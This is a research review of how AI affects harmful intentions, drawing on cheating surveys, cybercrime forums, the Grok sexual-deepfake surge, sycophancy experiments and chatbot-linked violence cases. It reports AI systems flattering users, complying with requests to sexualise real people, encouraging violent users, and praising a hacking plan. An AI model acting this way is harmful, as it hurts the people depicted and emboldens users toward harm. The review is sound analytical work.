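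Daniel Buck, a former teacher, objected in Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It* that the early survey had ended too soon. A high school senior had told him that classmates only started using ChatGPT heavily in 2023–24. A later survey, reported in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this objection. It covered 4,354 students at six American high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers concluded that AI had not altered patterns of academic integrity.

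Buck's other objection, that the same share of students may be cheating on more of their work, is harder to answer. Someone who copied one homework assignment a month in 2019 and now has a chatbot write five essays a month counts as one cheater both times. Because the surveys count people, they can detect a rise in the number of cheaters but can miss a rise in how much each one cheats.

Three of the Stanford researchers, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles, argue in the education magazine Kappan that AI has changed the method of cheating more than the amount. In 2019, between 21% and 30% of students, depending on the type of school, said they had recently paraphrased or copied a few sentences without credit. In 2023, the range was 25% to 31%. In the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, about one student in ten reported handing in a paper written entirely by AI. The researchers think a similar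 number handed in copied or purchased papers before then.

British universities show a similar change in method. The Guardian's *Revealed* and NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* report figures that The Guardian requested from 155 universities, 131 of which replied. The last row of the table adds the two kinds of case together.

| Proven cases per 1,000 students | 2019–20 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 (early figures) |
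|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional plagiarism | 19 | 15.2 | about 8.5 |
| Cheating with AI | none (before ChatGPT) | 5.1 | about 7.5 |
| Total | 19 | 20.3 | about 16 |

The total number of cheating cases that universities proved barely rose and then seems to have fallen, as we would expect if students who used to copy had switched to AI. But universities may catch a smaller share of AI cheating, because AI-written text, unlike copied text, usually has no source for an examiner to find. In that case, the true total could have risen while the proven total fell.

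### The newest figures

The most recent surveys show much wider use of AI, but they do not show how much of it is new cheating. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), a national sample of 1,003 American undergraduates (Dartmouth, 2026) reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of the 1,458 teenagers in a Pew survey said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often.

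Students may report less AI misuse by themselves than by others because they are hiding their own, but the gap does not prove it. If one student in ten hands in AI-written papers, a class of 30 has about three who do. The other 27 can truthfully say that they don't do it and that they know someone who does.

Other measures can overcount or undercount cheating. Turnitin, which sells AI-detection software, found at least some sign of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). That half includes work where the teacher allowed AI, and such software sometimes flags students who never used it. A study in Science of 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American universities found that only 5% of biology students cheated with AI. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell object in Times Higher Education's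 *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026) that students were asked only about submitting AI-generated content as their own work. That leaves out students who use AI to look up answers to multiple-choice questions, which are common in biology courses. The data also date from 2024, when AI systems were much less capable.

AI probably has not turned many honest high school students into cheats, at least up to 2024. We don't know whether students who already cheated now cheat more, or what effect the much stronger systems that came later have had.

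This does not contradict the die-roll experiments. Almost all of those participants were honest when they reported for themselves, so cheating had much more room to increase than it did among high school students, most of whom were already cheating in some way. Students could also ease their conscience before AI, for example by telling themselves that everyone cheats. And a student who wants a chatbot to write an essay still has to ask for it, which is more like writing explicit rules than turning a dial. Having an agent log into a course website and act on an instruction such as "keep my grades up" would be much closer to turning the dial.

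## Has AI drawn people into serious harm who would not have tried without it?

Köbis and colleagues could measure how many people cheated only because they had a dial, since they randomly assigned who got one. Researchers can't randomly assign tools for extortion or sexual abuse, so the evidence on serious harm comes from arrests, AI companies' reports, conversations among criminals and one very large episode on a social media platform.

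To show that an offender is an entrant, an investigator has to establish that he had never attempted that kind of harm before, and that without the AI he would not have attempted it later by some other method. Records may settle the first point, but even the offender may not know what he would have done without the AI.

### What a single case can show

In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no training in computing who had used chatbots to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Japanese press reports, he told the police that he wanted to make money and had thought AI could do anything. This sounds like activation, because he already wanted money and made a plan to get it because of what he believed AI could do. But criminals were already selling ready-made ransomware, so he might have bought some if he had not had AI.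 He also gave this explanation after his arrest, when an offender has good reason to say that AI made the crime easy.

An August 2025 threat report from Anthropic describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build it without Claude. It is unclear whether AI also gave him the idea, because Anthropic could see what he typed into Claude but not what he had done or wanted before he opened an account.

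Collecting more cases does not solve the problem, because the cases that come to light are not typical. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime with AI in a year, of whom 900 are experienced offenders and 100 are entrants. If police catch 2% of the experienced offenders and 20% of the entrants, who make beginners' mistakes, they arrest 18 experienced offenders and 20 entrants. Entrants are then more than half of those arrested but only a tenth of those who tried. Known cases also include too many spectacular successes, because these attract attention and people who give up after an evening leave no trace.

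Public records of AI incidents have similar gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from three databases that define an incident differently. About two thirds came from one that works from news reports. Of the 1,901 incidents the researchers could compare with company filings, the companies responsible for the AI had reported fewer than 2%. A journalist is more likely to write about a teenager who hacked a company with a chatbot than about one who did it with a downloaded script, so news-based records probably exaggerate the role of AI.

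Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that security firms gain by presenting small experiments with AI as a major trend, and that they rarely publish their data. They add that the striking published cases of AI-assisted hacking almost always involve groups working for or with governments. Such groups had their aims long before they started using AI.

### Did newcomers arrive on criminal forums?

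Hughes and colleagues looked for newcomers on cybercrime forums and chat channels, where earlier generations of young hackers had gathered. From a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts, they picked out 97,895 discussions that used AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read over 20,000 more.

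They were considering a possibility they call vibercrime. If people who cannot program can describe a program in ordinary language and have an AI write it, the skill needed for cybercrime might fall far enough to bring more people in. Those people would be entrants, drawn in because AI had made the crime feasible for them.

The researchers found little sign that AI had drawn people into serious harm they would not have tried without it. Beginners were very interested in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safety limits. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. But the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these services to learn to hack or to build a working tool. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

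AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with ordinary programming. Forum members said that a user has to know what to ask for and recognise when the answer is wrong. Beginners also had less need of AI because the forums already offered cheap or free scripts for most common attacks, and customers of the attack-for-hire sites did not need any skill. If a beginner who wanted to try cybercrime already thought it was feasible, AI could do little to make it seem more so.

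Hughes and colleagues also tried a more direct measure, using an AI model to label every discussion in which someone said that AI had personally helped them past a barrier. The model labeled 106, or about 0.1%. But when the researchers read the discussions, they found that its specific labels were wrong in almost every case, so they discarded the count. The finding that few beginners benefited therefore rests on the researchers' own reading, which is more trustworthy than the labels but harder for anyone else to check.

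Company seems to matter to newcomers as much as ability does. Many forum members wanted to learn from other people and belong to a group, and disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot instead. This fits the National Crime Agency's account of boys who seem to have picked up the aim from others on hacking forums. A chatbot used alone would be a poor substitute for that company.

Fraudsters have taken up AI more than hackers have. Hughes and colleagues found it in spam websites, networks of fake social media accounts and romance scams, all already heavily automated. People who ran such schemes used AI to run more of them, which is enabling. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud forum on the dark web, divides fraud into six stages and finds AI mainly where members build up their capabilities. The two stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money together contained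 only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. Nobody on the forum mentioned AI in connection with either stage in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release, and the first mentions came 18 and 27 months after it. The study concludes that its results only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

Hughes and colleagues added discussions up to 10 July 2026 and found that forum members had begun using Claude for programming on a large scale in January, much as legitimate firms had. Beginners still complained that they got nothing useful from it. But a new kind of post became common, in which someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it. This resembles the flood of new phone apps that hardly anyone uses. Some of these people may be entrants who started but got no further, although not everything forum members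 build is criminal.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only people who talk on open forums. Someone who learns everything from a chatbot has less reason to join one, so many beginners could start alone without any visible change on the forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, people would be selling AI-based tools and guides on the forums, and they found no serious market for these. That is a good argument about methods that spread from person to person, but a much weaker one about people who work alone and tell nobody. The forum research is fairly strong evidence that AI had not brought large numbers of capable novices into the established scene by mid-2026, but weak evidence about anyone outside it.

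Refusals may also be part of the explanation. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Beginners might have gained more from a capable system that did what they asked. At the end of 2025, users of a large social media platform gained access to such a system, though the requests it complied with were for a different kind of harm.

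### The Grok episode

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual way, usually without their consent. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) recount in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that early face-swapping programs required expertise. Newer image generators removed most of that barrier, and businesses grew up around them. Hughes and colleagues report that by 2023 a seller on one criminal forum was charging a dollar per picture.

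By 2025 a determined person with no skill could already get such an image. But Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that he had to find a service, supply a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. With Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, a user could write a short request under a woman's photograph, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture in the same thread.

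xAI, the company behind Grok, introduced the image-editing feature in December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

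Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the equivalent total across the platform at about 3 million. The group estimated that more than 23,000 showed children. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate estimate of about 6,700 images an hour during one 24-hour period in early January.

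X then limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). About a week later, it announced technical measures to stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothing in images. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, shows that the content changed sharply. Its figures are in the table alongside the others.

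| Period | Who measured | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| 1 to 7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | under 10% |
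| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | about 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures can be compared directly with each other. A count of pictures of people in bikinis or underwear includes some that the person shown had agreed to, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had carried out. They have no figures from before the restrictions, so their 3% cannot show how much the abuse fell.

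### Were the users new to it?

The surge probably involved many people, although all these estimates count images or conversations, and a few obsessive users could in principle have produced a large share of them. Even after the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues found 839 users who had got Grok to sexualise a real person, in a sample of public conversations covering about five weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, report that 1,880 people had posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. During the surge, Grok's public account was open to everyone on X, so the number taking part was probably much higher than in Fontana and colleagues' sample. The comparison with MrDeepfakes is rough, because the videos there took more work to make and because nobody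 knows how many Grok users had already tried a nudification app in private.

It is also hard to say what caused the surge, because the new feature and Musk's post came so close together. In the AI Forensics sample, about half of Grok's images already showed people in minimal clothing between 25 December and 1 January, when the surge had barely begun. So the later rise seems to have come mainly from many more requests of a kind that early users were already making.

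People could easily get the idea from one another. In the AI Forensics data, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post, and Grok answered in public. Each altered picture showed everyone reading the thread that this was possible, that it took one sentence and that other people were doing it. Musk's joke may have suggested that the platform's owner did not mind. In Wortley's terms, the pictures were prompts and the joke was a permission. Ajzen's theory would describe this as a change in the subjective norm and in perceived control at the same time.

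The episode is therefore the best candidate so far for AI giving large numbers of people a harmful aim. A man scrolling past a stranger's holiday photograph probably had no plan to make a sexual image of her. If he made one because he had just seen others do it, he is an entrant. His wish for that particular image was new but drew on an existing sexual interest, so whether this counts as activation or goal change again depends on how specifically one describes the aim. Other users already wanted to humiliate a particular woman, and Grok gave them a more effective way to harass her. Nobody appears to have interviewed a representative group of Grok users, so we cannot say how many were of each kind.

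The restrictions on making images with Grok on X should help answer this question, because people with a firm aim should have looked for another way to make them. Paying (verified) users accounted for 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, so most images had come from accounts that could no longer make them there without paying. But Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual images in private. When AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of X's casual users may have moved to the app or website, but nobody tracked whether individuals did.

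Some of the people who continued on X did so repeatedly. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone who had requested an image, had 1,526 confirmed cases between them, out of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image. Of these users, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56% of the total, and nine people accounted for a fifth of it. The other 669 had one confirmed case each, so even after the restrictions most of the people involved were occasional users. Their intention was not necessarily weak, because some may have tried repeatedly and been refused, and the study's total excludes refusals.

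### Users who went elsewhere

People on specialist forums behaved very differently when they lost a tool. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites. They estimated what would have happened in each deepfake section without the law and the closure, using a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site that had closely tracked the deepfake section's past activity.

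Activity rose on all three sites. One had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, along with 111 more newly active contributors. The request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, had about 3,300 more posts a week. This is substitution, which suggests that these people's intention did not depend on any one site. The "newly active" contributors may not be new to deepfakes, because the researchers counted anyone who had not posted on that site for two months, including people arriving from MrDeepfakes.

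This summary simplifies the timing. On the first site the rise began in March, before the House vote, perhaps because a British online safety law was coming into force. 4chan had been offline for much of April. Even so, no site showed the lasting fall we would expect if most contributors had been only casually interested.

On 4chan, the desire for fake sexual images often seems to have come before access to AI. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the site's request board and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a victim the user described as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. People had posted similar requests when volunteers had to edit the images in Photoshop. Giving strangers a colleague's photograph and waiting for a reply also takes more effort than typing a sentence under a post, so people who do it probably want the result more.

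Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list the motives that earlier research has documented, including money, curiosity, power, revenge and the desire to demean or silence someone. Ease should matter most for curiosity, because a curious person has less reason to put up with inconvenience than a man who wants revenge on a former partner. Surveys of young people have found too few offenders to test this. When the child-safety nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024, 2%, or about 24 people, said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone else, though others may not have admitted it.

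### Why the two fields differ

AI seems to have drawn many more new people into making sexual deepfakes than into cybercrime, partly because the tool does more of what the act requires. A would-be extortionist who gets working code from a chatbot still has to find a victim, get into their system, collect the money and avoid arrest. Someone making a sexual deepfake with Grok on X had to do little more than ask, and the platform also supplied the photograph and the audience.

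The money, effort and risk involved in acting matter too, as they did for Iris and her train. Before Grok, getting a fake nude took perhaps a dollar and a few minutes of searching. That could only have deterred people who did not want one very much, but there may have been a great many of them. Cybercrime still takes days of effort and carries a risk of prison, so passing curiosity is not enough to make someone attempt it, with or without AI.

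Another difference is that experienced members of the hacking forums often mocked beginners who posted their AI-written tools, whereas newcomers on X saw thousands of others doing what they were doing, at least for the first week.

Grok also refused few requests. AI Forensics notes that simple requests worked, so users did not have to get around any safeguards. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. The states allege that Grok was deliberately given weaker safeguards to attract users. If they are right, the company expected permissiveness to bring people in, but no court has yet ruled on the claim.

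A European Union ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce the ones it had. The ban gives researchers a second chance to see what people do when an easy tool disappears. If most users were casual, the number of people making these images in Europe should fall, even if the specialist forums become busier. To detect that fall, researchers would have to count people as well as images. They would also have to ask some of those who stopped whether they had ever wanted such a picture before they saw one.

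## Can conversation with an AI create or weaken a harmful intention?

Many of the newcomers on X probably got the idea of making sexual images from other people in the thread. Someone who talks to a chatbot in private has no other users around him, but the chatbot does reply. If Owen tells an assistant that he wants to get back at his manager, the assistant, unlike a gun, could approve of his plan, suggest a worse one, decline to help or talk him out of it. Its answer might change what he intends even if it gives him no practical help.

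Researchers cannot ethically try to talk volunteers into sabotage, so most of the experiments concern milder intentions, such as whether to apologise after an argument.

### Agreeable chatbots and apologies

AI models often agree with users more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

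The researchers then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

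Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with agreeable replies than with critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
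| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels and have often made up their minds. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote letters to the other person, and about 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones.

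The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect. They probably did not work by making people feel more capable, since anyone can apologise.

One of the experiments helps to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but the reply's effect on their judgement and their willingness to make up did not differ significantly between the groups. A flattering friend would presumably have much the same effect. AI could still matter because it is available at any hour and seems to flatter more readily than people.

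### Compared with no conversation at all

None of the three experiments included people who received no advice, so they cannot show which kind of reply changed people's minds. Suppose people who receive no advice rate their willingness to repair a conflict at 4.5. If an agreeable chatbot leaves that rating at 4.5 and a critical one raises it to 5, the two groups will differ by half a point even though the agreeable chatbot had no effect. They would differ by the same amount if the rating without advice were 5, the critical chatbot left it there, and the agreeable one lowered it to 4.5.

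In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or, in the control group, went straight to their decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

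Even so, the chat brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Making the chatbot even more agreeable weakened this effect, but still did not leave people reliably further apart than those who had not chatted. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to push people apart.

This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions some facts and objections the person had not considered. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to discount its flattery.

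This is good evidence that ordinary chatbots do not generally strengthen people's existing inclinations. It is weaker evidence about grudges, because someone dividing money in an experiment has not been brooding for weeks and cannot return to the chatbot every night. A few people can also move in the opposite direction from the average, and those few matter most for rare crimes.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives. But its main question is how AI affects people's satisfaction with their relationships, not what they intend to do.

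Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their moral trust in the chatbot (*d* = −0.18), but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make up with the other person. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval for willingness extends to *d* = 0.17.

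Under the situated inference model of priming, such a warning should have worked. Flattering advice may be different because it comes with reasons. A person can know that an adviser is biased and still find the reasons convincing.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of them (about 720), and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270).

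Some of these users had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives, then regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". This suggests that Claude had shaped their decisions, although people whose messages backfired also have a reason to blame Claude. Other users asked Claude to judge their neighbours, relatives or business rivals, and used its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive actions.

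The second pattern could be a change of goal, if a person came for an opinion and left wanting to escalate. But these users usually asked for the verdicts, and may have wanted support for something they already meant to do. The researchers could not know what the same people would have done without Claude. They also screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so we can learn little from the study about people who arrived with a harmful plan.

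The rates are low, but they probably leave out people who never came back to report what they had done. Even at 0.018%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 such cases every day.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another. Even at the lower figure, it did so about as often as it discouraged violence.

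One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. This looks more like goal change than activation, because he could not have had that grievance without his relationship with the chatbot. But he might have developed a different delusion without it. As early as 1919, psychiatric writing described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them.

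These 19 people came forward after being harmed, so they cannot show how common such cases are. Most of their chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with those spirals.

### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

Court records can show better than chat logs whether the intention or the conversation came first, because they also cover purchases, searches and travel. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent more than three weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the order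 of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Chail conceives a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar |
| February to April 2021 | He applies for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the Royal Family |
| September 2021 | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
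| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 11 December | Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | Sarai reassures him about going after his target earlier than planned, and he books a train ticket |
| 25 December | He gives himself up to an officer in the castle grounds |

The judge's findings suggest that Chail intended to kill the Queen before he talked to Sarai. Prosecutors claimed, according to Gizmodo, that he had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with the chatbot. But the judge was sure that Chail had applied for some of the jobs to get near the Queen, and found that the idea of killing her came before his mental illness. Chail had chosen his target, looked for a way to reach her and bought a weapon before he opened the app, so he already had an intention in Bratman's sense.

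Sarai may still have strengthened the intention. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his plans. Chail himself said that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. But for years he had also experienced other figures, which he called angels, and he said they encouraged him too, so we can't tell how much the chatbot added.

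It may also have helped to stop him. Chail told the police that he had been in position when he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. He gave this explanation two months after his arrest, when he had reason to say he had changed his mind. The judge nevertheless accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

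This is a case of persuasion rather than new ability, because Replika supplied neither the weapon nor the original aim. It also shows that classifying a chatbot as either encouraging or discouraging can be misleading, since Sarai did both within two weeks. Chail seems to have acted on the discouragement only at the last moment.

### Talking people out of a plan

The best-known experiment on dissuasion, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), concerns beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

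A change that lasts two months is unlike the fleeting effects in priming experiments. We would expect this if the conversation had given people reasons they kept believing. But a conspiracy belief is not an intention, and most people who hold one never plan to hurt anybody.

Correcting a belief should weaken a harmful intention mainly when the intention depends on that belief. A man who wants to attack a company because he thinks it is committing genocide no longer has that reason if he stops believing it. Chail's main grievance was a massacre that really happened, so an accurate history lesson would not have removed it. The reply he later remembered was about the purpose of his own life.

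The experiments on agreeable chatbots may also offer some evidence of dissuasion. If the critical chatbot caused the gap in willingness to apologise, eight rounds of disagreement made people more willing to make peace. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also moved away from their first inclination, even though the chatbot mostly supported it. These results suggest that conversation can weaken ordinary intentions, but it is much less certain that it can dissuade someone set on violence.

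### What a refusal does

After a refusal, a determined user may look for another method. Chail, for example, tried and failed to get a firearm on the dark web before he bought the crossbow.

People with weaker intentions may be easier to deter. The adverts warning that booter attacks are illegal seem to have put some customers off, even though the service was still for sale. If refusals work the same way, they should end some half-hearted attempts, delay others and send the most determined people elsewhere. A refusal that explains why the act is wrong or risky would be more like the adverts than a bare "I can't help with that".

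Chat logs are poor evidence of whether a conversation changed someone's intention. If Owen asks for malicious code, gets a refusal and closes the window, he may have dropped the idea, opened another assistant or started reading his book on networks. The company's log would look the same in all three cases. Advising users to seek help also doesn't guarantee that they will. Sharma and colleagues found that some heavily dependent users avoided other sources of support even though Claude had recommended them.

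An experiment on petty cheating could measure the effect safely. Researchers could let people ask an assistant to misreport die rolls, then randomly have it comply, refuse, or refuse with an explanation. Participants could then report the rolls themselves or switch to a second assistant that would cheat for them. The share of refused participants who cheated anyway would show how often a refusal changes only the method. A follow-up a week later would show whether those who stopped had changed their minds or only postponed cheating.

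### Praise for a harmful plan

An assistant could also affect intentions by helping people stick to them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant for people who get distracted at their computers. The user types what they intend to do and answers a couple of questions to make the intention more specific. The assistant then checks the screen every two seconds, praises the user for staying on task and sends a reminder when they get distracted.

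In a trial, 22 people were off task an estimated 10% of the time with the assistant and 17% with a simple reminder. Many also said that typing their goal helped, and one described it as "definitively deciding what I am going to do right now". This suggests that putting a vague wish into words can help turn it into an intention, at least for ordinary goals such as studying.

Choi and colleagues also illustrated how the assistant responds when the stated intention is to hack into a hospital server. It praised the user for watching a tutorial on phishing emails. When the user switched to a lesson on ethics, the assistant treated this as a distraction and prompted them to return to the hacking. None of the 22 participants used the assistant this way. The researchers suspect that the underlying model complied because its task was to judge whether the screen matched the goal, not to do the hacking.

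The user in this example already had the aim, so the assistant did not create it. But people abandon many plans through boredom, doubt or distraction, and an assistant that removes these obstacles could turn more plans into attempts, even without providing any technical information about hacking.

An assistant that can carry out tasks may affect people through both what it says and what it can do. Suppose Owen's assistant tells him that his anger is justified and can also write the code he needs for sabotage. Its approval may make sabotage seem more acceptable to him, and the code makes it feasible. In Ajzen's theory, attitude has more influence on intention when people feel more in control, so approval and ability together could affect his intention more than the sum of their separate effects.

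The experiments on sycophancy cannot test whether approval matters more when the assistant can also do the work, because they varied what the chatbot wrote but not what it enabled people to do. A better experiment would have four groups, in which the assistant either can or cannot do the task and either approves of it or stays neutral. Suppose 2% of people attempt some minor wrongdoing with a neutral assistant that cannot help, and that ability alone or approval alone raises this to 4%. If the two effects add up, the rate with both would be 6%. A rate of 10% would mean that approval has a larger effect when the assistant can do the task.

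## How do misuse threat models account for changing intentions?

If an assistant raised the share of people who attempt some wrong from 2% to 10%, it could multiply the harm by five even if each attempt were as likely to fail as before. So anyone who estimates the risk from AI misuse has to assume something about intention, if only that it stays the same. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

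expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Expected harm is an average, often measured in dollars per year. An actor is someone who makes at least one attempt, so the number of actors is the number of people who want to cause harm multiplied by the share of them who try. Activation raises that share, while goal change can raise the number of people who want to cause harm.

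The other factors also depend partly on intention. The number of attempts depends on how firm the intention is as well as on the resources each attempt takes, because a committed person tries again after a failure that would make a half-committed person give up. Harm per success depends partly on how much harm the person wants to do. The chance of success also depends a little on intention, since Ajzen expected confident people to persevere longer. Enabling can change any factor except the number of actors.

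### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people wish for a certain kind of harm. Without AI, 1% of them try once each, and 2% of those attempts succeed, so there are two successes. These numbers are invented, and every success does the same amount of harm.

| Effect of AI | People who try | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Doubles the chance of success | 100 | 4% | 4 |
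| Doubles the chance of success and the share who try | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| Doubles the share who try, but entrants succeed only at the old rate | 200 | 4% for the original 100, 2% for the 100 entrants | 6 |
| Doubles the chance of success but talks half of them out of trying | 50 | 4% | 2 |

A study of people who had already decided to try would find that AI doubled their chance of success in all four cases. But total harm could double, quadruple, triple or stay the same, depending on how AI changed the number of people who tried.

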